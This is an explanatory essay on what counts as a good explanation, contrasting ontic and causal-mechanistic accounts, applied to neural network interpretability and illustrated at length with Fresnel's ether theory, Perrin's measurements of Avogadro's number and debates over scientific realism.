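# Ontological and causal-mechanistic explanation: when an account of a neural network must name real parts and when it must give the steps

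## Two things an explanation can supply

An explanation tells us why something happened or why something is the way it is. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s over what an explanation must contain. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image recognition, have recently taken up the argument. They care most about two demands, and an account can meet either one without meeting the other. An *ontic* explanation names only things that really exist in the system. (Some writers say "ontological explanation", a broader label.) A *causal-mechanistic* explanation follows the causes from start to effect without leaving out a step.

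Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two examples of explanations that either name real parts or give causal steps, but not both. In the first, a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. Each event causes the next, but the aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all space, does not exist. In the second, a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms. Tungsten atoms exist, but the explanation doesn't give the steps that lead from the atoms to the heaviness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability requires both real parts and causal steps, along with two other conditions, so neither kind of explanation would satisfy them as an account of a neural network.

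Most of the pen answer is sound, since bottles and pens are real and a bottle can knock a pen off a desk. Replacing the aether with a draught or an elbow would make the answer ontic without changing its structure. How much the fault matters depends on what the person wants to do next. The aether answer is good enough for keeping the pen on the desk, because the person can just move the bottle. It won't help them keep the bottle still, because it names something that doesn't exist as the cause of the bottle's movement.

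### Is anything missing from the tungsten cube?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that the cube answer has no steps, but it is less clear that the answer should have any. Some arithmetic helps show why.

Tungsten atoms sit in a repeating pattern of small cubic cells, with an atom at each corner and one in the middle. Eight neighbouring cells share each corner atom, so every cell holds two atoms in all. The side of a cell is about 3.165 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The average tungsten atom has a mass of 183.84 atomic mass units, or u, and 1 u is about 1.6605 × 10⁻²⁴ grams. Dividing the mass in a cell by its volume gives the density:

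2 × 183.84 u ÷ (3.165 Å)³ = 6.105 × 10⁻²² g ÷ 3.170 × 10⁻²³ cm³ ≈ 19.3 g/cm³

Blocks of the metal do have that density. A cube five centimetres on a side weighs about 2.4 kilograms, while the same volume of water weighs 125 grams. The agreement is a fair check because neither input comes from weighing cubes. The side of the cell comes from X-ray measurements. According to *Tungsten*, from CIAAW (the international commission that sets atomic weights), the atomic mass has been based since 1991 on mass spectrometry, which sorts charged atoms by their mass.

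The first answer was slightly incomplete, because a metal's density depends on how closely its atoms sit as well as what kind they are. Gold atoms have about 7 percent more mass than tungsten atoms, but gold has almost exactly the same density because each of its atoms takes up about 7 percent more room. Giving both the kind of atom and the spacing completes the explanation, since the mass of the cube is the sum of the masses of its atoms and there is no process in between to describe.

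The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whose work in the 1970s and 1980s is central to most of this discussion, had names for the two kinds of explanation in the pen and cube examples. An *etiological* explanation explains an event by the earlier events that led to it. A *constitutive* explanation explains what a whole is or does by its parts and their organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) illustrates both with a balloon that expands in the heat. The etiological explanation is that the temperature rose. The constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside move faster on average and so hit the wall with greater force.

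The constitutive explanation of the balloon's expansion has steps: the molecules speed up, strike the wall harder and push it outward. Some wholes have a property because of what their parts do, and others because their parts add up. It therefore makes sense to ask for a causal chain for the balloon, but not for the mass of the cube. Other questions about the cube, such as how it got onto the desk, do have causal answers.

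Salmon used the word "ontic" in a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes his *ontic conception* as the view that explanations are themselves things or structures in the world, which a text or a model only represents. One can reject that view and still hold that an explanation should name real things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast the ontic kind with *epistemic* explanation, which makes something understandable or predictable, possibly by referring to things that do not exist. The aether answer was epistemic in that sense for the person who moved the bottle.

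### Laws, correlations and purposes

People often accept answers that give no causal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three common kinds, which appeal to a law, a correlation or a purpose.

One explanation of why a metal rod gets longer in a fire is that all metals expand with heat, each at a rate given by its coefficient of thermal expansion. For tungsten the coefficient is about 4.4 millionths per kelvin, so a one-metre rod that warms by 100 kelvin gains about 0.44 millimetres. A gold rod would gain about 1.4 millimetres. This is enough for an engineer who has to leave a gap at the end of the rod, but the law doesn't explain why metals expand or why gold expands about three times as much as tungsten.

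In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's causal-mechanistic explanation, the atoms of a hot rod vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing and so lengthens the rod. This leaves out why stronger vibration increases the spacing. If the atoms swung evenly about their resting places, heating would widen the swings without lengthening the rod. The rod grows because the force between neighbouring atoms resists squeezing more stiffly than stretching, so a wider swing carries the atoms further apart than it brings them together. Gaps like this are easy to miss, so an account offered with "no step left out" may still have one.

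Ice cream sales and shark attacks illustrate correlation. Suppose sales are higher on days with more attacks, so that a report of an attack lets a forecaster predict above-average sales with 85 percent confidence. If X is a reported attack and Y is above-average sales, then P(Y|X) ≠ P(Y), meaning that the probability of Y given X differs from the probability of Y alone. Even if the forecast is excellent, closing the ice cream stands would not protect swimmers, because hot weather brings people to both the beach and the stands.

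The standard example of explaining something by its purpose is that the heart exists to pump blood around the body. This answers a child who asks what the heart is for, but it is little use to a surgeon, who needs to know the chambers, the valves and the order in which the muscle contracts.

Metals, sharks and hearts are all real. Naming real things is often the easy part of an explanation, at least when they are large enough to see.

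### From Hempel's laws to Woodward's interventions

Explanation by law was once nearly the standard theory of scientific explanation. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set it out in 1948, and Hempel developed it in 1965. In their model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* covers at length, an explanation is a valid argument with true premises. Its conclusion describes the *explanandum*, the thing that needs explaining, and its premises include at least one law of nature without which the argument would be invalid. For example, an astronomer explains a future position of Mars by deriving it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present motions. On this view, we understand an event when we see that, given the laws, it was to be expected.

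Two counterexamples did much to discredit the idea that deriving a fact from laws and other facts is enough to explain it. In the first, the length of a flagpole's shadow can be derived from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow. The pole's height can also be derived from the length of the shadow, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. In the second, from Salmon, no man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so John Jones does not get pregnant. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the pills are not the reason he does not get pregnant.

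The tungsten cube raises the same problem as the flagpole, whose height can be calculated from its shadow but isn't explained by it. Working backwards from the metal's density and the side of the unit cell gives an atomic mass of about 183.8 u. This is a good estimate, but it doesn't explain why the atom has that mass. The usual explanation of the flagpole case is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. That doesn't apply to the cube, where the asymmetry is between parts and whole. So an explanation can have a proper direction even when it has no causal steps.

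Salmon first tried to solve this problem with statistics. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but low air pressure causes both, and once you know the pressure, the barometer adds nothing to your forecast. He hoped such patterns would identify the real causes, but they don't always. The statistics could be exactly the same if the barometer somehow lowered the pressure and the pressure then caused the storm.

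By 1984 Salmon had moved to a theory about physical processes, in which a *causal process* is one that can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball, for example, travels with the ball. A distortion made at one point in a moving shadow vanishes unless something keeps interfering, so a shadow is only a pseudo-process. A *causal interaction* occurs when two causal processes meet and both are changed afterward. Explaining an event then means tracing the processes and interactions that led to it and those that make it up. The demand for a continuous chain comes from this theory.

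Tracing a causal chain is still not enough, because a person can follow every link and pick out the wrong property as the explanation. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock showed this with a billiard table, a setting Salmon often used. The cue leaves blue chalk on the cue ball, which then passes both chalk and momentum to the eight ball. Both travel along the same unbroken path, so we can't use the idea of carrying a mark to show that the momentum explains where the eight ball goes and the chalk does not.

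From the 1990s onwards, the "new mechanists", a group of philosophers who looked mainly at biology, shifted attention from causal chains to organised wholes. In 2000, Machamer, Darden and Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from start to finish. Later writers dropped the requirement of regularity because some mechanisms work only once. They defined a mechanism as a set of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon.

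The greenhouse effect is a clear case of a mechanism. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, the warm ground gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb the infrared on its way out. The order and position of the parts matter. For example, the ground would cool if the gases were moved away from the Earth. The mass of the tungsten cube, however, would stay the same if any two of its atoms were swapped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a property that is a simple sum of the properties of the parts "aggregate" and distinguishes it from mechanism, so by that standard the cube's mass has no mechanism.

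Philosophers disagree about how much detail a description of a mechanism needs. Carl Craver holds that an account with relevant details missing is only a *mechanism sketch*. Critics reply that leaving details out can improve an explanation, or at least do it no harm. Craver and David Kaplan have answered that they never asked for every detail, only for some about what is inside the mechanism.

James Woodward's approach, set out most fully in 2003, starts from experiment. C causes E if some possible *intervention* on C, meaning a change made from outside that affects E only through C, would change E or its probability. Pushing the barometer needle down with a finger does not bring a storm, so the reading does not cause the storm. The approach also handles the billiard case, since striking the cue ball harder would change where the eight ball goes but wiping off the chalk would not, so the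 chalk is not a cause. On this view, a good explanation answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

Two features of the test matter a great deal for neural networks. First, it can establish a cause without revealing any of the steps. A randomised trial can show that a drug brings about recovery without showing how. Second, a causal claim may hold over only part of the possible range. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far you stretch it, until you stretch it too far and it breaks.

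The explanation of the cube's weight answers what-if questions fairly well, even though it includes no steps. Natural tungsten is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. We can calculate, before anyone makes one, that a cube of pure tungsten-186, whose atoms have a mass of 185.95 u, would weigh a little over 1 percent more than an ordinary tungsten cube of the same size.

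### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a calculation in many stages, called *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes on a new list. The unit that produces each number in the new list is called a *neuron*, by loose analogy with the brain. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 2 and 3 and has the weights 0.5 and 1. Its total is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4. In many networks, a neuron replaces a negative total with zero and passes on a positive total unchanged, so this neuron passes on 4.

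That number is the neuron's *activation* for that input. Researchers also use the word for the whole list of numbers at an intermediate point in the network. Activations change with each input, while the weights stay the same.

A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. A training procedure sets its weights by adjusting them a little at a time, over an enormous number of examples, so that the predictions improve. In current language models, each layer adds to a shared running list of numbers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a typical neuron as adding its activation multiplied by its own fixed list of numbers.

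All of these numbers can be inspected. A printout of every multiplication in a run would name only real things, the weights and activations, and would leave out no step. It would be both ontic and causal-mechanistic, but almost nobody could learn anything from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly observe that we know a network completely at the level of its arithmetic and still don't understand it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the computation but opaque to a human reader. A shorter account in words a person can use needs larger parts, which raises the questions of whether those parts are real and whether the steps between them are the ones the network takes.

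The usual larger parts are features and circuits. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network supposedly represents, such as a text's being in French, usually as a pattern or direction in its activations. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that supposedly carries out some task. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, described its research as finding the features and then describing the circuits through which they interact, which comes close to addressing the two demands in turn. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the company's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms in a network, but over the past year it has turned towards work with a nearer use, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Answering such a question may require much less than the full mechanism.

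Researchers still disagree about what the right parts are. For some years most of the field thought neurons were a bad candidate, though they look like the obvious one. Anthropic (2023) pointed out that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. They hope that each item is a feature.

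In 2026 several groups returned to neurons as the unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as the items of a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence, and blames much of the apparent muddle in the old image model on design faults and weak tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron they studied fires on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Gospels, but in both cases it adds the name John, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about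 1 percent of the time or less.

Researchers find out what a part does by intervening on it. *Ablation* removes a part's activation. *Patching* replaces the activation with one from another input. *Steering* adds or subtracts a feature's pattern during a run to change the output.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (5, 0), instead of the thousands in a real one, and a researcher believes that the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents French text. The strength of the feature is then 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. To ablate the feature, the researcher subtracts three times the direction, which leaves (3.2, −2.4) and a strength of zero. To steer towards French, the researcher adds twice the direction to the original activation, which gives (6.2, 1.6) and a strength of 5. To patch, the researcher runs the network on a French text, copies the activation from the same point, and substitutes it for (5,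 0). In each case, the researcher lets the network finish its calculation from the altered activation and examines the output. If the direction does represent French, ablation should make the network worse at continuing French text, and patching should make it treat an English text as French.

These are interventions of the kind Woodward had in mind, and they give researchers more control than physiologists generally have, since a researcher can set any number in the network to any value and run the same input again. But they have the same limits as a drug trial. An ablation that ruins the output shows that the part matters, but not how. Steering can also succeed with more than one candidate for the part. Shone and Dunlap found that the fixed lists belonging to neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as patterns from methods that need training. Successful steering is therefore weak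 evidence that the network itself was using the added pattern.

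## The ether and the atom: two unseen things that explained well

Long before anyone built a neural network, physicists were asking whether a successful explanation had named real parts. In the nineteenth century they had theories about two things nobody could see, the ether (also spelled "aether") and atoms. Physicists now think that atoms exist and the ether does not, but a physicist in 1840 who judged the two theories by their predictions would have favored the ether.

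### Fresnel's vibrating medium

Augustin Fresnel, a French road engineer, developed his theory of light between about 1815 and his death in 1827. He treated light as a vibration that travels through an elastic medium, the ether, much as a flick of the wrist travels along a stretched rope. The ether had to fill glass and water as well as the space between the stars, because light passes through all of them. The theory therefore gave causal steps from the lamp to the eye, with each bit of ether moving and pulling the next.

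It also had a large gap, which makes it what Craver calls a mechanism sketch. Fresnel worked backwards from the known behaviour of light and never described an ether whose mechanics would produce that behaviour. An ordinary elastic solid, for instance, carries push-pull waves as well as sideways ones, and nobody has found push-pull waves in light.

His formulas were much better than his mechanics. When light strikes a surface head on, the share that reflects is

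R = ((n − 1) ÷ (n + 1))²

where n is the refractive index, the speed of light in empty space divided by its speed in the material. For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, so R = (0.5 ÷ 2.5)² = 0.04, or 4 percent. Physics students still do this calculation, for example in Kiel University's *Solution to Exercise 5.2-1*, and it matters to anyone who makes cameras. A lens with ten bare glass surfaces lets through only 0.96¹⁰ of the light, about 66 percent, which is one reason manufacturers coat them.

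The theory also predicted things nobody had seen. In 1818 Fresnel entered a prize competition at the French Academy of Sciences. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, believed that light consists of particles. He worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and offered this as an objection. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot. The spot appears because every point on the rim of the disc is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves from the whole rim arrive there in step and add up. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, the philosopher Laudan (1981) says this is as clear a case of empirical success as any.

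The ether also helped explain how light travels through moving water. Astronomers have to tilt their telescopes to allow for the Earth's motion, as a person walking in the rain tilts an umbrella. The tilt depends on the ratio of the Earth's speed, about 30 kilometres per second, to the speed of light. Light travels only three quarters as fast in water, so filling the telescope with water should increase the tilt by a third, but it makes no difference. Fresnel explained this by supposing that the ether is at rest in space and that a moving transparent body carries light along at only a fraction of the body's speed, 1 − 1/n², where n is its refractive index. For water n is about 4/3, so the fraction is 7/16. Water flowing at 7 metres per second should therefore add about 3 metres per second to light's usual speed in water, 225,000 kilometres per second.

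Hippolyte Fizeau detected an effect of about this size in 1851 by sending light with and against a current of water. In 1887 Michelson and Morley called this part of Fresnel's theory "fully proved" in *On the relative motion of the earth and the luminiferous æther*, partly because they had repeated Fizeau's experiment.

### What became of the ether

Michelson and Morley then tested the other part, the claim that the ether is at rest while the Earth moves through it. They split a beam of light in two, sent the halves out and back at right angles to each other, and brought them together again. Where the halves overlap they make fringes, bright and dark bands that shift if one half arrives a little later than before. If the Earth is moving through the ether, a round trip along the direction of motion takes slightly longer than one across it. Turning the apparatus by a quarter turn swaps the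 two paths, so the fringes should move by

2D × v²/c²

where D is the length of each path in wavelengths, v the Earth's speed and c the speed of light. By bouncing the light between mirrors, Michelson and Morley made D about 11 metres, or 2 × 10⁷ wavelengths of yellow light. The ratio v²/c² is about 10⁻⁸, so they expected a shift of 0.4 of a fringe. They mounted everything on a block of stone floating on mercury, because an earlier version had been so sensitive to vibration that Michelson could see the fringes only in brief intervals, even at two in the morning.

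The measured shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected shift and probably less than a fortieth. Since the shift depends on the square of the Earth's speed through the ether, that speed could be no more than a quarter of the Earth's orbital speed, and was probably less than a sixth.

Michelson and Morley concluded that Fresnel's stationary ether was wrong, but not that there was no ether. They suggested repeating the experiment on a mountain, where the Earth might carry less of the ether along with it. Hendrik Lorentz kept the stationary ether by supposing that moving objects shrink in their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect.

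Einstein's 1905 paper *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* made that repair unnecessary. Einstein assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion and that light in empty space always has the same speed, whatever its source is doing. From these assumptions he could derive what physicists needed, and he called the ether "superfluous". The physics no longer depended on the ether, though this didn't prove that the ether doesn't exist.

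Einstein kept James Clerk Maxwell's 1860s theory of electricity and magnetism, in which light is a wave in electric and magnetic fields. Maxwell believed in the ether and, according to Laudan, thought it was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. But his equations work without it, and Fresnel's reflection formula follows from them in a few lines.

The parts of both fields that run along the surface of the glass must have the same strength on either side. If the electric strength is 1 for the incoming wave, r for the reflected wave and t for the wave inside the glass, the electric condition is 1 + r = t. In suitable units, the magnetic strength equals the electric strength outside the glass and is n times the electric strength inside it. It changes sign for a wave travelling backwards, so the magnetic condition is 1 − r = nt. Together these conditions give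 r = −(n − 1)/(n + 1), and squaring r gives Fresnel's R. Fresnel took r to be the size of a movement in the ether, whereas in Maxwell's theory it is the strength of a field.

The drag formula survived too. Einstein's rule for combining speeds gives light in moving water a speed of (c/n + v) ÷ (1 + v/(nc)), where v is now the speed of the water. For any ordinary current this is almost exactly c/n + v(1 − 1/n²). So Fresnel's fraction was right, even though there is no ether for the water to drag.

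### Perrin counts grains of resin

The atom fared much worse than the ether in the nineteenth century. John Dalton's atomic theory of 1808 explained why elements combine in fixed proportions, but chemists could at best work out the ratios between atomic weights, and they disagreed about those for decades. Measurements of vapour densities fit the theory so poorly that in 1836 the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas said he would like to erase the word "atom" from science.

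The kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, also made a prediction that was plainly wrong. A gas needs more heat to warm by the same amount when it is free to expand than when it is not. If molecules are smooth hard balls, the ratio of the two amounts of heat should be 5/3, or about 1.67, but experiments gave 1.4. Maxwell wrote in 1860 that this discrepancy overturned the whole hypothesis (van Fraassen, 2008, *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*).

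Evidence from tiny particles in water settled the matter for most physicists. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw through his microscope that such particles jiggled without stopping. In 1888 Louis-Georges Gouy ruled out obvious causes such as vibration and light. The motion continued at night in a country cellar as well as beside a busy street, and it didn't change when he cut the light by a factor of a thousand. One remaining explanation was that water molecules were knocking the particles about.

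Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, found a way to test this with numbers. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion spreads them out. Its density halves about every 6 kilometres. Perrin reasoned that if molecules are knocking the particles about, visible grains in water should behave like very heavy gas molecules, with the same average energy of motion as any other molecule. They should thin out with height in the same way, but over a much shorter distance.

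Perrin used gamboge, a yellow resin, and sorted it in a centrifuge until the grains were nearly all the same size. He found their radius by counting how many grains made up a known mass, and checked the result against the speed at which a cloud of them sank. The two methods gave 0.212 and 0.213 micrometres. Then he left the mixture to settle and counted 13,000 grains through a pinhole that let him see only a few at a time. At heights of 5, 35, 65 and 95 micrometres, the grains were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. The number roughly halves with each 30-micrometre rise, which fits the constant ratio that kinetic theory predicts.

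This is enough to calculate Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a mole of any substance (32 grams of oxygen, for example). The equation is

(RT ÷ N) × ln(lower count ÷ upper count) = energy needed to lift one grain from the lower level to the upper one

where R is the gas constant, which comes from measurements on ordinary gases, T is the absolute temperature, and ln is the natural logarithm. The calculation goes as follows:

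- A grain has a volume of (4/3)π × (0.212 × 10⁻⁶ m)³ = 3.99 × 10⁻²⁰ m³.
- The resin is denser than water by 206.7 kg/m³, so a grain has 8.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg more mass than the water it displaces.
- Lifting it 90 micrometres against gravity takes 8.25 × 10⁻¹⁸ × 9.81 × 9 × 10⁻⁵ = 7.28 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
- At 20 °C, RT is 2,437 joules per mole, and ln(100 ÷ 12) is 2.12.
- So N = 2,437 × 2.12 ÷ (7.28 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7.1 × 10²³.

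Perrin reported 7.05 × 10²³ for Avogadro's number, about 17 percent above the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³. The formula uses the cube of the radius, so an error of about 5 percent in the radius would be enough to explain the difference.

Across his other series, Perrin varied the mass of the grains by a factor of 40 and used a second resin, mastic, whose grains weigh much less in water. The best values of N from these series were between 6.5 and 7.5 × 10²³. He pointed out that before the experiment nobody could have ruled out that the grains would spread evenly, which would have made N zero, or settle in a heap at the bottom, which would have made it infinite.

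### Fifteen estimates of one number

Perrin then collected estimates of N from other parts of physics. His table has fifteen entries, which he gave in units of 10²³:

| Phenomenon | N (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases, with the volume of the liquid | more than 4.5 |
| Viscosity of gases, with their electrical properties | less than 20 |
| Viscosity of gases, with their exact compressibility | 6 |
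| Grains at different heights | 7.05 |
| Distance a grain wanders in a given time | 7.15 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Diffusion of dissolved substances | 4 to 9 |
| Movement of ions in water | 6 to 15 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |
| Charge on droplets that form around ions | 6 to 9 |
| Charge on fine dust | 6.4 |
| Total charge radium gives off | 6.2 |
| Rate at which radium decays | 7.05 |
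| Helium that radium produces | 7.1 |
| Infrared radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |

The helium entry shows how different the methods were, because its calculation doesn't involve resin, gravity or water. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger had counted 3.4 × 10¹⁰ alpha particles per second from a gram of radium. Each alpha particle becomes a helium atom. Radium that has built up its decay products gives off four times as many, or 1.175 × 10¹⁶ a day. James Dewar had measured the helium produced as 0.37 cubic millimetres a day, or 1.652 × 10⁻⁸ moles. Dividing the number of atoms by the number of moles gives N = 7.1 × 10²³.

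Some of this impressive agreement is luck. Two entries in the table are exactly 7.05, and both are too high. The one from radium's decay relied on a half-life of 2,000 years, when the real figure is about 1,600, and on a particle count that was a little low. With modern figures the same calculation gives 6.02, so the match to three digits means nothing. But the rough agreement does need explaining, because so many unrelated methods gave about the same 24-digit number when most of them could have been wrong by a factor of a thousand.

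The entry for wandering grains comes from a test of a prediction that Einstein made in 1905, the same year he dropped the ether. He predicted that for a grain of radius a in a liquid of viscosity η, the average square of the distance moved along any given direction in a time t should be RTt ÷ (3πηaN). For Perrin's gamboge grains in water at 20 °C, the square root of this is about 1.3 micrometres for a second and 10 micrometres for a minute. *Einstein, Perrin, and Avogadro's Number* quotes Einstein as writing that a failure of the prediction would be "a weighty argument" against the molecular theory of heat.

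The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had wanted to base physics on energy instead of atoms, accepted in 1909 that atoms exist. The mathematician Henri Poincaré did so soon afterwards. Ernst Mach, the best-known sceptic, never clearly did. When Perrin received the Nobel Prize in 1926, the presenter credited him with putting "a definite end to the long struggle" over whether molecules exist.

### Does success show that the parts are real?

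The usual argument for believing in unseen things is the *no-miracles argument*. If there were no atoms, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that a theory about atoms kept making correct predictions. Scientific realism is the view that our best theories are at least roughly true and that the things they name exist. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related argument about neural networks.

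But a physicist in 1850 could have said the same thing about the ether and the bright spot. Laudan built his attack on cases like this. He listed theories that succeeded in their day but whose central terms, according to current science, refer to nothing. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston in chemistry, caloric (a fluid that supposedly carried heat), and two kinds of ether. He also gave examples of the reverse. Alfred Wegener was right that continents move, but his theory failed for about thirty years. So naming real things is neither necessary nor sufficient for a theory's success.

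Some entries on Laudan's list are weaker than others. The theory that four bodily fluids govern health, for example, never predicted anything as surprising as the bright spot. Realists can reasonably require that a theory successfully predict new phenomena, which would remove several entries. But the ether would remain on the list, so realists still have to explain Fresnel's success.

Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg's *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) offers two replies. The first is that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing. The second is that the old terms may refer to something after all, and that "ether" was perhaps always a name for the electromagnetic field, which Fresnel described badly. I think the second reply counts too many terms as referring. If a term refers to whatever causes the phenomena, then "caloric" refers to the motion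 of molecules, and almost any theory would name something real.

John Worrall defended a more modest position, *structural realism*, which holds that we should believe a successful theory's account of how quantities relate to each other, but not its account of the nature of the things that have them. Fresnel's formulas are the ideal example, because they carried over into Maxwell's theory unchanged while the ether disappeared. They may not be typical, though, since later theories more often keep older equations only as approximations.

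The mathematician Max Newman raised an older logical problem against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If we claim only that some things exist and that some relation between them has a certain structure, the claim is true of any collection with the right number of members, because we can always define a relation with that structure on it. Four chairs can have the structure of four generations of a family if we list which chair counts as the parent of which. To say more than how many things there are, we have to say something about which relations are real.

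Other realists, among them Philip Kitcher, reply that we should believe only the parts of a theory that its successes depend on. This reply handles the bright spot well. To derive the spot, you need waves that add up when they are in step, which light still has, but you don't need to know what is waving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* discusses which parts of theories tend to survive.

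The drag of light by moving water is a harder case. Fresnel derived the fraction of the water's speed that is added to the light's by assuming that water contains more ether than empty space does and carries only the surplus along. His derivation depended on that assumption, which is false. Critics also object that we can identify the parts of a theory responsible for its success only afterwards, by looking at what survived. Maxwell, for example, would have counted the ether among those parts, because he thought waves needed a medium.

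Ian Hacking proposed a different test in 1983. Physicists at Stanford had told him they changed the charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons, and he concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real". This is *entity realism*, which accepts things that we can use to produce effects elsewhere, whether or not our theories about them are true. Atoms have passed this test since 1989, when Donald Eigler at IBM moved 35 xenon atoms one at a time to spell the company's name. But the test would not have helped in 1909, because Perrin could manipulate only grains. The test would also count "holes" in semiconductors as real, because engineers can move them around, even though a hole is a place where an electron is missing. Steering a neural network raises the same worry, that something we can manipulate may not be a real part.

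### Salmon and van Fraassen on Perrin

Salmon thought Perrin's case rested on the agreement between the methods. If two students hand in the same essay, and neither copied from the other, we conclude that both copied from a third source. Similarly, if measurements on radium and resin give the same N, and neither influenced the other, they must have a common cause, which is that matter comes in separate pieces of a particular size. Perrin himself had noticed that this independence mattered, and he mentions that the helium calculation was done only after he had published his own result.

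Simple arithmetic shows why independence matters. Suppose that only 1 in 100 candidate theories is true, that true theories always pass a given test, and that false ones pass 5 percent of the time. A theory that passes once is still probably false, since its chance of being true is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 percent. Colin Howson gave this sort of reason for saying that the no-miracles argument leaves out how many false theories there are. If the theory passes two independent tests, its chance of being true rises to 80 percent, and after three it is nearly 99 percent. If the tests share a hidden assumption, the extra passes raise that chance much less.

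Van Fraassen thinks the fifteen methods do share an assumption, because none of them measures N without help from theory. Perrin had to assume that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule, and the helium calculation rests on the assumption that helium consists of atoms. Van Fraassen compares this to Newtonian mechanics, where you can work out the ratio of two masses by hanging them over a pulley and timing their fall, but only if you already accept Newton's laws. On his reading, Perrin completed a century of work on giving the theory's quantities measurable values, and showed that different ways of measuring them agree. Van Fraassen calls this *empirical grounding*, and he doesn't think it proved that atoms exist.

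This doesn't make the tests circular, because they could have failed. Suppose we don't know R in the gas law PV = RT. A reading of P = 2, V = 3 and T = 30 gives R = 0.2, and a second reading of P = 3, V = 1 and T = 15 gives 0.2 again. Had the second temperature been 11, R would have come out as 0.27, and the mismatch would have been evidence against the law, even though we used the law to calculate R both times.

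Both sides accept the same numbers but disagree about whether the agreement among them needs an explanation. Salmon thinks it does, and that atoms are the only good explanation available. Van Fraassen thinks scientists have done their job once the measurements agree. He can cite the end of Perrin's paper, which shows how to eliminate N. If one law gives N in terms of measurements on resin and another gives it in terms of measurements on radium, setting the two expressions equal gives a law that mentions only things we can observe.

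I find Salmon more convincing here. The combined law is true, but without atoms it is very strange. Nobody would have thought to look for a connection between the decay of radium and the settling of resin, and the only known way to derive one is to suppose that both substances are made of countable pieces.

### What Perrin had that Fresnel lacked

Fresnel could not say how much ether there was. The speed of a wave in an elastic medium depends on the medium's stiffness divided by its density, so measuring the speed of light gives only the ratio. If you double both, every prediction stays the same. Chemists had had much the same problem with Dalton's atoms, since they could compare the weights of two atoms but could not say what either weighed. Perrin and his contemporaries eventually determined the weights of atoms, but nobody managed to determine the ether's stiffness and density separately.

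Physicists could work out the ether's speed past the Earth in two ways. Fresnel's explanation of the telescope tilt required about 30 kilometres per second. Michelson and Morley's experiment put the speed below 7.5. Lorentz removed the conflict by proposing that objects shrink as they move through the ether, but then no experiment could detect the ether's speed.

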